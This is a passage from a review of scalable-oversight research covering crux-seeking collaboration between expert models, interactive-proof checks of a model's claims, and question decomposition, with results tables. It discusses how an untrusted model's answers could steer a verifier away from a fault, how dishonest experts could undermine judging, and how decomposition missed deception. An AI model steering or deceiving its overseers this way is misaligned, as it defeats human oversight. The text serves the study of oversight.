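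In an older experiment with people, the research organisation Ought (2020) showed each participant a single step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. From the claim alone, people could not tell whether it was true. Judging the steps gave better results for some arguments. But Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the ratings of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

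A narrower question can also be just as hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of asking how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Experts may disagree about the experiment's relevance as much as about whether the system is scheming. Splitting a task helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and nobody knows whether they do for this kind of research.

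### Experts who look for the crux

Jiang, Chen and colleagues, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), have two experts search for the crux of their disagreement, the premise, step or subquestion on which it turns. The procedure is as follows:

1. The experts answer the question separately and give their reasoning. If they disagree, they continue.
2. Each expert reads the other's reasoning and lists every conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each one, it notes whose argument is stronger.
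3. Each expert keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning and rates its confidence.
4. The experts repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads both final answers, with the reasoning, and decides.

In the debates used for comparison, the experts had to defend their first answers to the end. All the experts and judges were language models, and the judges in the main test, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the experts. The 620 test items were multiple-choice questions from three very difficult exams. For each question, exactly one of the two experts had started with the right answer. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

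| Who decided, and how | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after separate advice from both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after collaboration | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

On average, collaboration beat debate by 12.9 percentage points and separate advice by 5, though it did worse than separate advice for the first pair of experts. Debate was a very weak baseline, because flipping a coin between the experts' first answers would have been right half the time. Trusting the stronger expert would have worked slightly better than collaboration, although a judge may not know which expert that is.

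Collaboration's advantage over debate also varied. It was only 4.3 points for the first pair, and debate won in two of the twelve combinations of exam, judge and experts. With two stronger judges, debate was ahead by about 3 points. Collaboration still won in eleven of twelve combinations when Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each expert was right about half the time, which suggests that the weaker expert was not simply deferring to the stronger one.

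The judge contributed very little to these results. The experts agreed in 607 of 619 completed discussions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. The accuracy figures therefore mostly measure how often two models agree on the right answer. The judge had a dispute to settle in only 12 discussions, far too few to show whether judges err less on a narrowed question.

When the experts agree on a wrong answer, the judge will almost certainly approve it, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest exam, with GPT-4o and Claude as experts, the judges were right only 38% of the time because the experts had usually settled on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call for safeguards against the trap. They also assume that the experts are honest, and write that a dishonest one would threaten collaboration as much as debate.

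There is a gap in the proof that collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak and the experts are well calibrated. The proof scores an expert by comparing the probability it assigns to the right answer with whether it chose that answer. An expert that assigns the right answer a 10% chance, and so picks the wrong one, gets a nearly perfect score (an error of 0.1² = 0.01). By the proof's reasoning, that score means the expert is wrong at most 4% of the time, but it is wrong every time. Closing the gap would require assuming that experts are rarely both confident and wrong, which largely rules out the agreement trap by assumption.

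One of the paper's examples shows how an unclear question can lead the experts toward such a trap. The puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and the question is "Which is the correct intermediate result?" The answer key has 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, which is 3 + 3, and Claude answered 3/7.

After reading each other's reasoning, Claude and GPT-4o swapped answers. Claude had listed the meaning of "intermediate result" as a conflict but conceded it, reasoning that 6 appeared in more attempts and was therefore more likely to be the intended answer. If GPT-4o had not changed its answer in the same turn, the two would have agreed on 6 and stopped. Instead they swapped back, and GPT-4o then accepted 3/7. Claude's last message identified a better crux: GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left out one of the sevens. The puzzle's rules are enough to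 resolve that point, whereas the question doesn't define the correct intermediate result.

### A dialogue as a series of checks

Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) consider a person who must decide whether to accept a model's claim. They treat the conversation as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The claim stays fixed. In each round the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person accepts the claim after enough passes, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out first.

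Two quantities determine how much a passed check is worth:

- *q* is the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly.
- *e* is the highest chance that the person carries out the check wrongly. (Zhang and colleagues use *c* = 1 − *e*.)

A check can be relied on to catch a false claim only if it would expose the fault and the person makes no mistake. This happens with probability at least (1 − q)(1 − e), so a false claim passes n checks with probability at most

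[1 − (1 − q)(1 − e)]ⁿ.

Any mistake by the person might cause a true claim to be rejected. If the model always supplies usable details, a true claim therefore passes all n checks with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Checking this by doing the full multiplication by hand is slow and error-prone. The person can instead draw a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with the same list multiplied by C. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ for at least half of all such lists, so q = 0.5. The next table shows the guarantees for two error rates.

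| Checks | False claim accepted, e = 1% | True claim accepted, e = 1% | False claim accepted, e = 10% | True claim accepted, e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50.5% | at least 99.0% | at most 55.0% | at least 90.0% |
| 3 | at most 12.9% | at least 97.0% | at most 16.6% | at least 72.9% |
| 5 | at most 3.3% | at least 95.1% | at most 5.03% | at least 59.0% |
| 6 | at most 1.7% | at least 94.1% | at most 2.8% | at least 53.1% |

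Unclear wording would raise the error rate, e. In the conference example, a check might require that a speaker's sessions not clash. If one session ends at 10:30 and the next starts then, some people will call that a clash and reject a sound schedule. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by stating that back-to-back sessions are allowed. If unclear wording raised e from 1% to 10%, the person would need six checks instead of five to keep false acceptances below 5%. True claims would be harmed more, because their guaranteed chance of acceptance would fall from 95% to 53%.

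Misreadings also tend to repeat, like those of the survey respondents who confidently counted a floor lamp as furniture. Suppose that one person in ten misreads the check in every round and always passes the claim, while everyone else makes no mistakes. The average error rate is 10%, but a false claim now survives six checks with probability up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁶, or about 11%, instead of 2.8%. More checks can never bring this below 10%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires the limit on e to hold in every round, whatever happened earlier. Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate doesn't establish such a limit. For an unclear check, it may be impossible to find a limit low enough to be useful.

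They also prove that several small checks can meet error targets that one large check misses, but only if each small check is sufficiently easier. In their example, five random checks meet a 5% limit on false acceptances, while multiplying the tables directly gives a rate of 6.2%. That comparison depends on a made-up figure for how difficult the multiplication is. Halving the figure lowers the rate for direct multiplication to 3.4%, which also meets the limit.

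### When the answers steer the next question

A person normally chooses the next question based on the last answer, so the model has some influence over what the person checks. If an answer mentions that the keynote room was hard to book, the person may look into that room and never reach the panel where the conflict is. The guarantee would then fail even if the person did every check perfectly, because those checks would be unlikely to expose the fault.

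Zhang and colleagues respond by mixing in random checks. Before the conversation starts, the person writes a complete list of the schedule's requirements. Each round has a fixed chance of using a check picked at random from this list. Otherwise, the person may follow up on anything. The model can't distinguish random checks from follow-ups. Only the random checks count toward the guarantee, because the model might have influenced what the person chose to follow up on.

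This protection can require an impractical number of rounds. In the example, a schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements, and a conflict may violate only one, so a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. If the person errs on 10% of checks, they need 332 passes to limit false acceptances to 5%, even if every check is random. If only one in five is random, they need 1,663. With that many checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is practically zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker, and would settle the matter if the person made no mistakes. Random checks are efficient for the multiplied tables because any error there shows up in at least half of the checks.

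The judge may also ask the model what a term means. That uses up a round without adding evidence, and the explanation comes from the same model whose claim the judge is reviewing.

Nobody has tested the protocol with people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model questioned another, using a method from *Trust but Verify* (2026). In a stricter version of that method, the questioning model challenges the weakest subclaim, and imprecise language is a reason to challenge it. On a graduate-level science exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of a stronger model's right answers without revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The simulations used neither the prescribed checks nor the acceptance rule, so they don't test the theorems. Models may also be poor substitutes for human judges, since Carro and colleagues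 found that people corrected their judgments through debate and weaker AI models did not.

### Who words the smaller question?

The interactive proof's guarantees apply only to the claim as written. If an organiser turns "Does the schedule work?" into "Are there any conflicts?", the schedule can pass every check even though it puts the two most popular talks at the same time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must separately justify the step from the original claim to the formal one. They also exclude contested judgments and questions about preferences, which have no agreed test of truth. This rules out much of what people ask in a deliberative poll.

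When experts word the smaller question, they may overlook points that matter. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each of 59 basketball games nine times from the same evidence. They then compared the forecasts in pairs to find cruxes, the factual questions on which the forecasts differed. Comparing two forecasts yielded about 4 distinct cruxes, but comparing all nine yielded 28. Two experts who resolve their own disagreement may therefore miss most of the questions on which further experts would have differed. The number of cruxes depends on the subject, though, and levelled off at about 5 for a set of 15 world events.

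Asking a model to name the cruxes in advance doesn't solve this. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts actually differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. After grouping similar cruxes, Reber and colleagues found that 13% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Shuffling the labels at random would have given 39%. They counted every crux equally, so the ones the model missed may have mattered less. They also didn't test whether the cruxes help people decide.

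*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested narrowed questions with people. GPT-5-mini split each of 191 questions into about nine subtasks and answered them. Participants then answered the subtasks on which the model was less than 80% confident, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. Compared with people working without help, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories. But people answered only 0.5% of the subtasks for those questions, so the gain is little evidence that people judge small questions better. On the graduate-level science exam, accuracy fell by 42 points, although only about 15 questions came from that exam.

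Accuracy didn't change on the questions about whether an AI system was behaving deceptively. When a conversation contained gardening advice, for example, the model wrote subtasks about the gardening and none about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. Participants could therefore answer every subtask correctly without addressing the original question.

Models don't always lose the question in this way. Reviewers in *FineVerify* (2026) examined 60 compound search questions that GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash had broken down, and 59 of the breakdowns kept all the original requirements. A compound question lists its requirements, so a model can take them one at a time. Deception is harder to divide because it depends on the purpose of the whole conversation. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to preserve the original question's purpose in the subtasks, but they have not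 tested this.
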